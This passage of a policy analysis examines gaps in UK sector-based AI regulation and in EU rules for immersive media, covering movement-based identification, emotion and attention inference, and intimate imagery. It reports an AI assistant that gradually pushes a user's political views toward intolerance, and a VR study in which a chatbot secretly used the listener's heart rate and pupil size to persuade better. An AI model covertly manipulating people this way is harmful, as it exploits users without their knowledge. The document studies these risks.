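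Each reading makes sense in its own sector, and I doubt a single statutory definition would improve on all three. But, as in Canada, no sector regulator covers a supermarket that uses the same software to screen job applicants.

### Three people looking for a remedy

In 2023 the Ada Lovelace Institute commissioned the law firm AWO to find out how much protection the British approach would give in practice. AWO's lawyers examined three hypothetical cases: an employer using AI to manage shifts, a lender analysing biometric data in a mortgage application, and the Department for Work and Pensions using a chatbot to advise people on benefits. They asked the same five questions about each case, assuming that the government's plans were in place and that a pending data protection bill had passed.

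| Question | Shift management | Biometric mortgage check | Benefits chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the law impose requirements in advance? | Limited | Medium | Low |
| Would a regulator probably prevent the harm? | Unlikely | Medium | Very unlikely |
| Could the person discover and prove the harm? | Low to medium | Poor | Poor |
| Is there a right to redress? | Medium | Good | Medium |
| Is it practical to use that right? | Impractical | Practical | Practical |

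The mortgage applicant does best, because the FCA has strong enforcement powers and the Financial Ombudsman Service settles disputes for free, without her needing a lawyer. But to complain, she has to know that something went wrong, and the software's logic is so opaque that she will probably think she was turned down for ordinary reasons.

The worker can go to an employment tribunal if the system discriminates against him or contributes to his dismissal. If it only gives him worse shifts, he has almost no recourse. Data protection law might help, but he would need to bring a civil claim. The benefits claimant can appeal against a decision and eventually complain to an ombudsman, but the DWP's compensation scheme is voluntary and may not cover losses from bad advice, such as a missed rent payment.

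The shift and chatbot cases depend heavily on two regulators that cover the whole economy, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) for data protection and the Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC) for discrimination. AWO concluded that it was "not realistic" to expect them to protect people reliably, because they lacked the powers, resources and information, and hadn't always used the powers they had. By contrast, the FCA reported in April 2024 that it had recruited over 75 data scientists. Many of them may work on things other than AI supervision, such as finding scam websites, but the figure gives some idea of what a well-funded sector regulator can do.

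The institute also listed activities with no regulator clearly in charge, including recruitment, much of education and policing, benefits administration, tax fraud detection and retail. AWO's grades are lawyers' judgements on three invented cases, so they don't measure how often people are harmed. In those cases, a person's protection depended mostly on the sector where the harm happened, as one would expect from a design that relies on existing regulators.

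### Which gaps have closed

The Data Protection and Digital Information Bill would have relaxed the ban on fully automated decisions with serious effects, letting organisations make many more of them if they offered safeguards such as a way to contest the result. The bill lapsed before the 2024 election, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made a similar change, keeping the stricter rule mainly for especially sensitive data. The general law now probably gives less protection to someone challenging an ordinary automated decision than it did in 2023.

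AWO returned to the subject for the institute in December 2025, this time studying AI assistants that act on a user's behalf. MLex's *UK law inadequate for protection against advanced AI assistants, study finds* (2025) reports its conclusion that the law in England and Wales offers "no meaningful protection" against the harms these assistants cause. Tech Policy Press' *UK laws do not provide effective protection from chatbot harms* reports significant gaps in all four of the study's scenarios. In one, an assistant gradually reinforces a user's political views until they become more intolerant. No obvious sector regulator handles that, and the user is unlikely to notice it. The law firm Wiggin reports that the institute plans to work on proposals for reform.

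The government has since said it will bring AI chatbots under the Online Safety Act, which Ofcom enforces. That could help with harmful content, but not with a benefits chatbot that gives a claimant the wrong deadline.

No general AI bill has become law. The best-known attempt, a private member's bill by Lord Holmes, a member of the House of Lords, failed to pass, and DataGuidance reported that he planned in 2024 to reintroduce it. Such bills rarely succeed without government support. However, in a nationally representative survey that the Ada Lovelace Institute published in June 2023, 62 per cent of people said that laws and regulations would make them more comfortable with AI. The survey answer doesn't distinguish between support for one general act and support for better sector rules.

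### The commission on AI in healthcare

The MHRA's commission published its recommendations on 10 September 2026, after hearing from more than 12,000 people. The MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) compares its main proposal to the L-plates on learner drivers' cars. A new model would start under close supervision and tight limits, and would get fuller authorisation if it performed well. For example, a tumour detector might start in four hospitals, with a radiologist reading every scan independently, before the MHRA allowed it elsewhere.

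The commission also recommended:

- monitoring of AI devices throughout their working life
- a public way to search for safety information about a particular device, including adverse incidents
- fines for manufacturers that don't comply with the law
- a way for the MHRA to authorise future changes to a model in advance, much as the FDA does in the United States
- closer checks on some of the many AI products that their makers have themselves placed in Class I

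The commission also wants the health department to bring the relevant bodies together so that patients have a remedy if AI leads to care below a reasonable standard. It wants contracts to divide responsibility between manufacturers and hospitals, so that frontline staff don't carry all of it. The commission had to ask for this more than three years after the government announced its contestability principle, which suggests that the principle had achieved little on its own.

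Before the report, the commission received 761 responses to a call for evidence that ran from December 2025 to February 2026. About 73 per cent of respondents thought the current framework was insufficient to ensure safety and performance, according to HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026). People who answer such calls tend to have a complaint, so the figure may not represent the views of doctors or patients in general. The law firm Browne Jacobson's *AI in healthcare* summarises the findings as calling for significant reform but not a complete overhaul.

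The recommendations are not yet binding, and the government has not formally responded. Jennifer Dixon, who runs the commission's research partner, the Health Foundation, thinks the real test will be whether the National Health Service has the skills and systems to monitor AI at the scale now needed. The MHRA can order a manufacturer to track errors, but hospital staff have to notice them.

### The FCA and the Treasury Committee

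The FCA doesn't plan any extra regulations for AI. It argues that broad rules about outcomes suit fast-moving technology better than detailed ones. Besides the Consumer Duty, it relies on the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which makes named executives personally accountable for parts of their firm, including when those parts use AI.

The House of Commons Treasury Committee, which scrutinises financial regulators, criticised this stance in its January 2026 report, *Artificial intelligence in financial services*. According to the law firm Linklaters' *FCA set deadline for giving UK firms more AI guidance*, the committee accused the authorities of a "wait and see" approach that exposed consumers and the financial system to potentially serious harm. It wanted the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of 2026 on how its consumer protection and accountability rules apply to AI.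 It also wanted the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud providers as "critical third parties", suppliers so important that regulators can oversee them directly.

The Treasury, the Bank of England and the FCA all rejected the criticism that they were taking a "wait and see" approach to AI (Wiles, 2026, *Regulators reject AI “wait and see” criticism*). Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, told the Treasury Committee that the Bank was already acting (2026, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*). The Bank had some evidence for this. Its 2023 principles on model risk deliberately took account of AI, and it is working on simulations of AI trading agents to see when they might all buy or sell at once (Regulation Tomorrow, 2026, *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services*). The Treasury said it expected to make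 its first decisions on critical third parties this year.

I think the regulators were right that their rules already applied, but the committee was right that this wasn't enough. A bank manager who knows that the Consumer Duty covers her credit model still doesn't know what evidence of fair treatment would satisfy the FCA. Respondents to an FCA and Bank of England discussion paper had generally supported rules that don't single out any technology, but they could support such rules without knowing how to follow them.

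In October the FCA published *AI in financial services* (2026), a set of examples of good and poor practice drawn from its supervision and from firms' live tests. This met the committee's deadline without adding a new rule. According to LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026), the examples are meant to help firms apply the existing framework. A firm whose system resembles none of them therefore still has to work out for itself how the framework applies.

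The FCA's own review of AI in retail finance, led by its executive director Sheldon Mills, found a different limit. *FCA's Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services* (Kirk, Toms and colleagues, 2026) reports that the review found the present framework a credible foundation, but concluded that supervising firms one by one can't deal with the concentration risk that the Cyber Risk Institute also raised. If 30 lenders use one supplier's model and an update makes it reject self-employed applicants, each lender may see only a small dip in approvals, even though all 30 now reject self-employed people.

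The FCA's rules mostly bind the firms it authorises, which may not include their AI suppliers. The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (November 2026) sets out expectations for technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms. After the Mills Review, the FCA committed to reviewing the boundary of what it regulates within three to six months, according to A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review*, which would mean by early January 2027.

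## Immersive media: a domain without an AI code of its own

Immersive media, also known as extended reality (XR), include virtual, augmented and mixed reality. Virtual reality (VR) replaces the user's whole view. Augmented reality lays text or images over the real surroundings, for example through smart glasses. Mixed reality ties virtual objects to real places, so a virtual dog can appear to sit on a real sofa. Companies use XR in games, education, training and other areas, so it spans several sectors. Neither the EU nor the United States has a binding AI code specifically for XR.

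In immersive media, AI runs characters that talk with users, generates scenes and objects, and infers things about people from their gaze, movements and voice. The characters and generated scenes are optional, but a headset has to track the user's head, usually 60 to 144 times a second, to draw the right picture, so it always collects data that could be used to infer things about the user.

### What movement gives away

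Beat Saber is a VR game in which players slice blocks in time to music. Some players install an extension that uploads a recording of each game to a public leaderboard so that others can check the score. In *Unique Identification of 50,000+ Virtual Reality Users*, Nair, Guo and colleagues (2023) used these recordings to train a model on five minutes of head and hand movement from each of 55,541 players. Given 100 seconds of movement from other sessions, the model picked the right player from among all 55,541 94.33 per cent of the time. Given 10 seconds, it did so 73.20 per cent of the time.

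The players were all doing the same thing, though, and the model also had information about the blocks they were trying to hit. It chose from a list that always included the right person. The study therefore shows that a new username and avatar do little to hide a player's identity within one game, but not that someone who plays Beat Saber could be recognised in a virtual meeting.

Research has grown quickly since then. *SoK* (Ibragimov, Vasina and colleagues, 2026) reviews 134 papers on the privacy of movement data in XR, 100 of them published after August 2022. It sorts the papers by what an attacker could learn, and some cover several risks.

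| What the data could reveal | Papers on attacks (62) | Papers on defences (50) |
|---|---|---|
| Who someone is | 49 | 42 |
| Health and bodily signs such as heart rate | 8 | 6 |
| Age, gender and similar traits | 8 | 6 |
| Attention, stress, emotion or engagement | 7 | 1 |
| Behaviour, intentions and preferences | 3 | 8 |

Hiding someone's identity doesn't necessarily hide their other traits. Researchers can often turn a model that recognises people into one that predicts their gender by changing only the labels on the training data.

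The defences are also hard to compare because researchers tested them on groups of 4 to 56,082 people, with a median of 61. If a defence cut an attacker's success rate to 10 per cent, the attacker would do only twice as well as guessing in a group of 20, but would still identify about 5,500 of the Beat Saber players.

Only 3 of the 50 defence papers study methods that work before the sensors record anything, such as shoes that change how a person walks. Only these methods protect users from the headset's maker, which receives the data first. Ibragimov and colleagues point out that makers are at least identifiable companies that the law can reach, unlike a stranger who records someone's avatar.

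### Characters that respond to the body

*Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a chatbot argues better when it secretly receives data on how the listener's body is reacting. Twenty-four people wearing VR headsets each had four spoken conversations with a chatbot that argued against an opinion they held. In two of the conversations, the chatbot received data on their heart rate and pupil size. The researchers told participants about the sensing only after the second conversation.

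Before they knew, participants rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 with the data and 2.33 without. Across all four conversations, participants moved at least one point towards the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 conversations with the data and 12 of 46 without.

After the researchers disclosed the sensing, the gap in the ratings shrank from 1.42 points to 0.33, but the study found no clear evidence that the effect on people's opinions shrank too. This matters because the law relies heavily on notices. The evidence is weak, since the sample was small and disclosure always came halfway through, when people may also have been tired of arguing.

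Unlike the other version, the chatbot with the data was also instructed to infer the person's state and choose a matching tone, so part of the effect may come from those instructions. The researchers gave the chatbot no visible body because they wanted to avoid the social reactions that avatars provoke. A mixed-reality study, *Emotional Expression in Persuasion by Quadruped Virtual Agents* (2026), tests visible virtual animals. Its results suggest that they persuade better when they look at or move towards real objects in the room, which an ordinary chatbot can't do.

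Harassment poses a different problem because the harasser is often another user. The AI Act regulates AI systems, so it does little for someone whose avatar is cornered and groped by a stranger. *Reality Check* (2024), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, recommends that platforms give users a variety of safety tools and settings, which would help whether or not AI is involved.

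### Identification and emotion under general law

Suppose a company runs a virtual clothes shop in the EU. Customers visit by headset and talk to an AI sales assistant.

The AI Act's definition of biometric data is broad enough to cover movement data that lets a virtual shop recognise a customer who opens a new account under a false name. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* include gait and eye tracking among behavioural biometrics. According to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, the Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems treat remote identification as high-risk if the person takes no active part, but not if they knowingly take part, as with a sensor at a door. Secretly recognising the customer is therefore probably high-risk, while letting her log in with a nod is not. The shop could argue that anyone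 wearing a headset is taking part, but the customer doesn't know that her movements identify her.

Unlike the high-risk requirements, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies, and it gives special protection to biometric data that a company processes to identify someone uniquely. Until the shop tries to match her, the same recordings are probably ordinary personal data, so the GDPR protects them less strictly even though they make the identification possible.

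The shop might also sort its customers into groups. The Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) treat a system that infers illness from a patient's gait as high-risk, but not one that infers age or gender. Measuring a customer so that a jacket fits her avatar would probably not be high-risk either, because the Act exempts features that are ancillary to another service and strictly necessary for technical reasons.

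The Act has specific rules for emotion recognition, which it defines as identifying or inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data. Inferring emotions is illegal at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons. Elsewhere, emotion recognition is high-risk, and since 2 August 2026 the organisation using it has had to tell people about it.

The Commission interprets "workplace" to include virtual spaces, so a virtual shop may not track the moods of staff who work there as avatars, but it may track customers' moods. Similarly, the Commission allows people to use VR language courses that read their emotions if they buy the courses for themselves, but it doesn't allow schools to require students to use them.

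heise online's *Brussels Orders Algorithms* reports that the draft high-risk guidelines cover smartwatches that detect feelings while tracking heart rate. A headset that does the same with pupil size would be hard to distinguish.

According to Covington, the notice must reach everyone exposed, including children, by the time of first exposure, and it can be written, spoken or an icon. The duty falls on the deployer, and someone using AI privately at home isn't a deployer. If the customer buys a relaxation app that reads her stress levels, the maker could argue that it is only the provider, and then nobody clearly owes her the AI Act's notice.

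Data protection law alone can also restrict emotion recognition. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* describes a 2022 case in which Hungary's data protection authority found that Budapest Bank had breached the GDPR by using AI to analyse emotions in customers' and employees' voices. The authority ordered the bank to stop analysing emotions, though it did not classify the voice data as biometric.

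### Why attention may not count as emotion

Advertisers will probably care more about what a customer looks at than about whether she is happy. Recital 18 of the AI Act's introductory text lists examples of emotions: happiness, sadness, anger, surprise, disgust, embarrassment, excitement, shame, contempt, satisfaction and amusement. Attention isn't among them. The recital excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue, and the mere detection of obvious expressions, gestures or movements.

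Suppose the customer looks at a jacket for six seconds and her pupils widen. The classification depends on what the shop's software concludes.

| Conclusion | Emotion recognition? |
|---|---|
| She looked at the jacket for six seconds | No, this only records eye movement |
| She is tired | No, fatigue is a physical state |
| She paid attention to the jacket | Unclear |
| The jacket excited her | Yes, excitement is on the list |
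| She is about to buy it | Probably, since the definition includes intentions |

The Commission's guidelines on prohibited practices contain examples that support both answers on attention. A school may use eye tracking to check for cheating in online exams because the software infers no emotions, but it may not use an emotion recognition system to infer its students' interest and attention. The second example seems decisive, and the German regulator, Bundesnetzagentur, takes a similar view. Its *Prohibited practices* lists a system that monitors the attention of students or teachers as an example of a banned practice.

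But the Commission's example starts from a system that is already an emotion recognition system, so it doesn't show that a system becomes one by measuring attention. Under the guidelines, "emotions" should also be read broadly, which helps the customer, but a court could decide that attention is a mental state and not a feeling. Ibragimov and colleagues avoid this problem by grouping attention with stress and emotion, and the law could group them the same way.

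Outside schools and workplaces, if attention counts, the system is high-risk and the shop must tell its customers about it. If not, the shop can sell advertising by the second of gaze under ordinary GDPR rules. Those rules still require a legal basis and an explanation to the customer, but not the AI Act's checks on accuracy or human oversight.

### An assistant that manipulates

The AI Act bans systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, and systems that exploit vulnerabilities such as age or disability. The ban applies only if significant harm results or is reasonably likely. Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) adds that the harm must be plausibly linked to the distorted behaviour.

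If the sales assistant reads the customer's pulse and talks her into a jacket that costs €80 too much, the harm is probably too small for this rule to apply. Persuading a lonely customer to spend his savings would be different. If 100,000 customers bought the overpriced jacket, they would lose €8 million in total, but each would have a weak case under this rule, so consumer law is a better fit.

The Act's disclosure duties have a wider reach. The provider must make sure people know they are talking to an AI system, unless it is obvious. That exception should be narrow in immersive media, because the assistant and the other shoppers all appear as avatars. But this disclosure doesn't tell the customer that the assistant is reading her pulse. She learns that only if the system counts as emotion recognition, or from a privacy notice. The experiment by Wei and colleagues suggests that even then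 she may remain easier to persuade. Stephenson Harwood, a law firm, also points out that notice doesn't make the underlying use lawful.

If the assistant is a realistic copy of a famous actor, it may also be a deep fake, which the shop would have to label. Customers know that the shop is virtual, but they may still believe that the actor is speaking to them.

### The 2026 ban on intimate material

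The 2026 amendments banned AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic intimate material of identifiable people without their explicit consent. The ban has applied since 2 December. It covers "images, videos, audio or similar material" but doesn't mention VR, avatars or immersive media. A three-dimensional body that users can walk around isn't quite an image or a video, but "similar material" would seem to mean little if it excluded one.

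The realism test also suits immersive content. According to the European Union's amending regulation, the person's face, voice or body must look or sound credible, however unrealistic the setting. The test therefore covers a lifelike naked avatar of a colleague riding a dragon, but not a cartoonish or physically impossible body, even if everyone in the virtual room knows whom it represents.

The virtual shop's changing room shows clothes on a copy of the customer's own body. The regulation allows try-on applications if they expose no intimate parts, or if the person depicted has given explicit consent. But if customers can upload a photo of someone else and remove the clothes, the provider breaks the ban unless it has reasonable and adequate safeguards, such as filters that block the result and a way to report misuse. This applies even if the provider never intended the tool for this.

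The ban on use covers only deployers who set out to make such material. Since the Act doesn't count private users as deployers, a man who undresses a neighbour's avatar at home probably falls outside the ban, although he may be committing a crime under national law. The ban also doesn't cover one user groping another's avatar, because no AI system has generated anything.

No published source seems to map these five risks to the AI Act, so the table below is an interpretation of the legal texts. Its rows on identification and emotion depend partly on draft guidelines.

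| Risk | AI Act | GDPR | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identification by motion | High-risk if the person takes no active part | Special protection once a company uses the data to identify someone | Stored recordings that nobody has matched yet |
| Inference of emotion | Banned at work and in education, with exceptions; elsewhere high-risk, with notice | Applies to the underlying data | Notice for people using an app at home |
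| Inference of attention | Probably banned in schools, unclear elsewhere | Ordinary rules | Advertising that follows the user's gaze |
| Manipulation by an AI character | Banned if significant harm is likely; the character must be recognisable as AI | Applies to the data used to tailor the pitch | Small losses for many people |
| Sexual imagery of real people | Banned if realistic, identifiable and without consent | Applies to images that identify someone | Cartoon-like avatars, private users and groping by other users |

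### Two voluntary frameworks

The XR Safety Initiative, a non-profit group, published the first version of *The XRSI Privacy Framework* (2020) more than two years before NIST released its AI RMF. It inherits from a different general framework, NIST's framework for privacy, as Voices of VR's *Discussion of XRSI's Privacy Framework 1.0 from 2020* explains. The group replaced NIST's five functions (identify, govern, control, communicate and protect) with four (assess, inform, manage and prevent). Because of this change in structure, the XRSI framework follows NIST's less closely than a profile such as the American banks' 230 control objectives does. The group planned a second version for the end of 2023.

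Spivack and Berrick (2023), in *Risk Framework for Body-Related Data in Immersive Technologies*, set out a second approach for the Future of Privacy Forum. It is for organisations that collect data about people's bodies, and Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding Body-Related Data Practices and Ensuring Legal Compliance in Immersive Technologies* lists its four steps. The virtual shop might follow them like this:

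1. **Map data practices.** The shop records that it collects head position, gaze and pupil size, why it needs each, and which companies receive them.
2. **Evaluate legal obligations.** It checks the GDPR and the AI Act, and looks for changes on the way, such as the high-risk requirements due in 2027.
3. **Identify risks.** It notes that gaze data could reveal a customer's health or sexual interests.
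4. **Implement best practices.** It stops sending pupil size to advertisers and deletes raw gaze data every night.

These steps don't follow the AI RMF's four functions, and the framework starts from data rather than AI. It seems to be a standalone guide that refers users to whatever general law applies. Both frameworks would help with identification, emotion and attention. They are less useful for sexual imagery, where the danger comes from the system's output and the victim may never have worn a headset.

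It is unclear how many companies follow either framework. The clearest documented use is in a thesis by Tooker (2021), who analysed the XR Safety Initiative's framework and interviewed 29 experts and practitioners. Neither framework appears to have a published crosswalk to the AI RMF or the AI Act, so a company that follows one still has to work out what else the Act requires.

### A dedicated code or changes to general law

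Pearlman and Scharlat (2021), in *Virtual Worlds Need REAL Governance of Privacy and Safety*, argue that XR needs its own security and privacy framework. Pearlman founded the XR Safety Initiative, so she has a stake in the answer, but XR is unusual in that refusing all movement tracking amounts to refusing to use the headset. Tooker concludes that a yes-or-no choice about consent won't suffice in XR.

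A dedicated code could set conditions on the use of body data instead of simply allowing or banning it. It could require headsets to give each app only the data it needs, so that a film app receives data on the viewer's head direction but not her hand tremors. It could also set a standard test for privacy defences, with a minimum number of participants. NYU Stern's report recommends that companies erase raw and derived body data as soon as the device no longer needs them. That rule needs exceptions, since Beat Saber players want their recordings kept as proof of their scores.

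The case is weaker for the other risks, because headsets aren't the only devices that create them. Phones, laptops and cars can have cameras that track a user's eyes, and a chatbot on a smartwatch could read a pulse just as one in VR could. A rule on attention that applied only to headsets would leave out most of the people it should protect. Immersive media also lack a regulator like those for banks or aircraft, so somebody would have to set one up or give the job to an authority with other priorities. A headset for treating phobias may already be regulated as a medical device, and workplace rules already cover an employer's training simulator, so a code for immersive media would add another layer of rules to both.

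General law can also adapt. The 2026 amendments took less than eight months from the Commission's proposal to adoption, and the words "or similar material" were enough to extend the ban on intimate imagery to virtual bodies. Inferring attention from gaze may not need an amendment, because the Commission could say in its final high-risk guidelines whether it counts as emotion recognition, though guidelines don't bind the courts.

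It is probably best to settle attention, manipulation and intimate imagery in general law and to write a technical standard for movement data. The people who write that standard need to know how precisely a headset must track a hand to avoid making users feel ill, and the drafters of a general AI law cannot be expected to know this.
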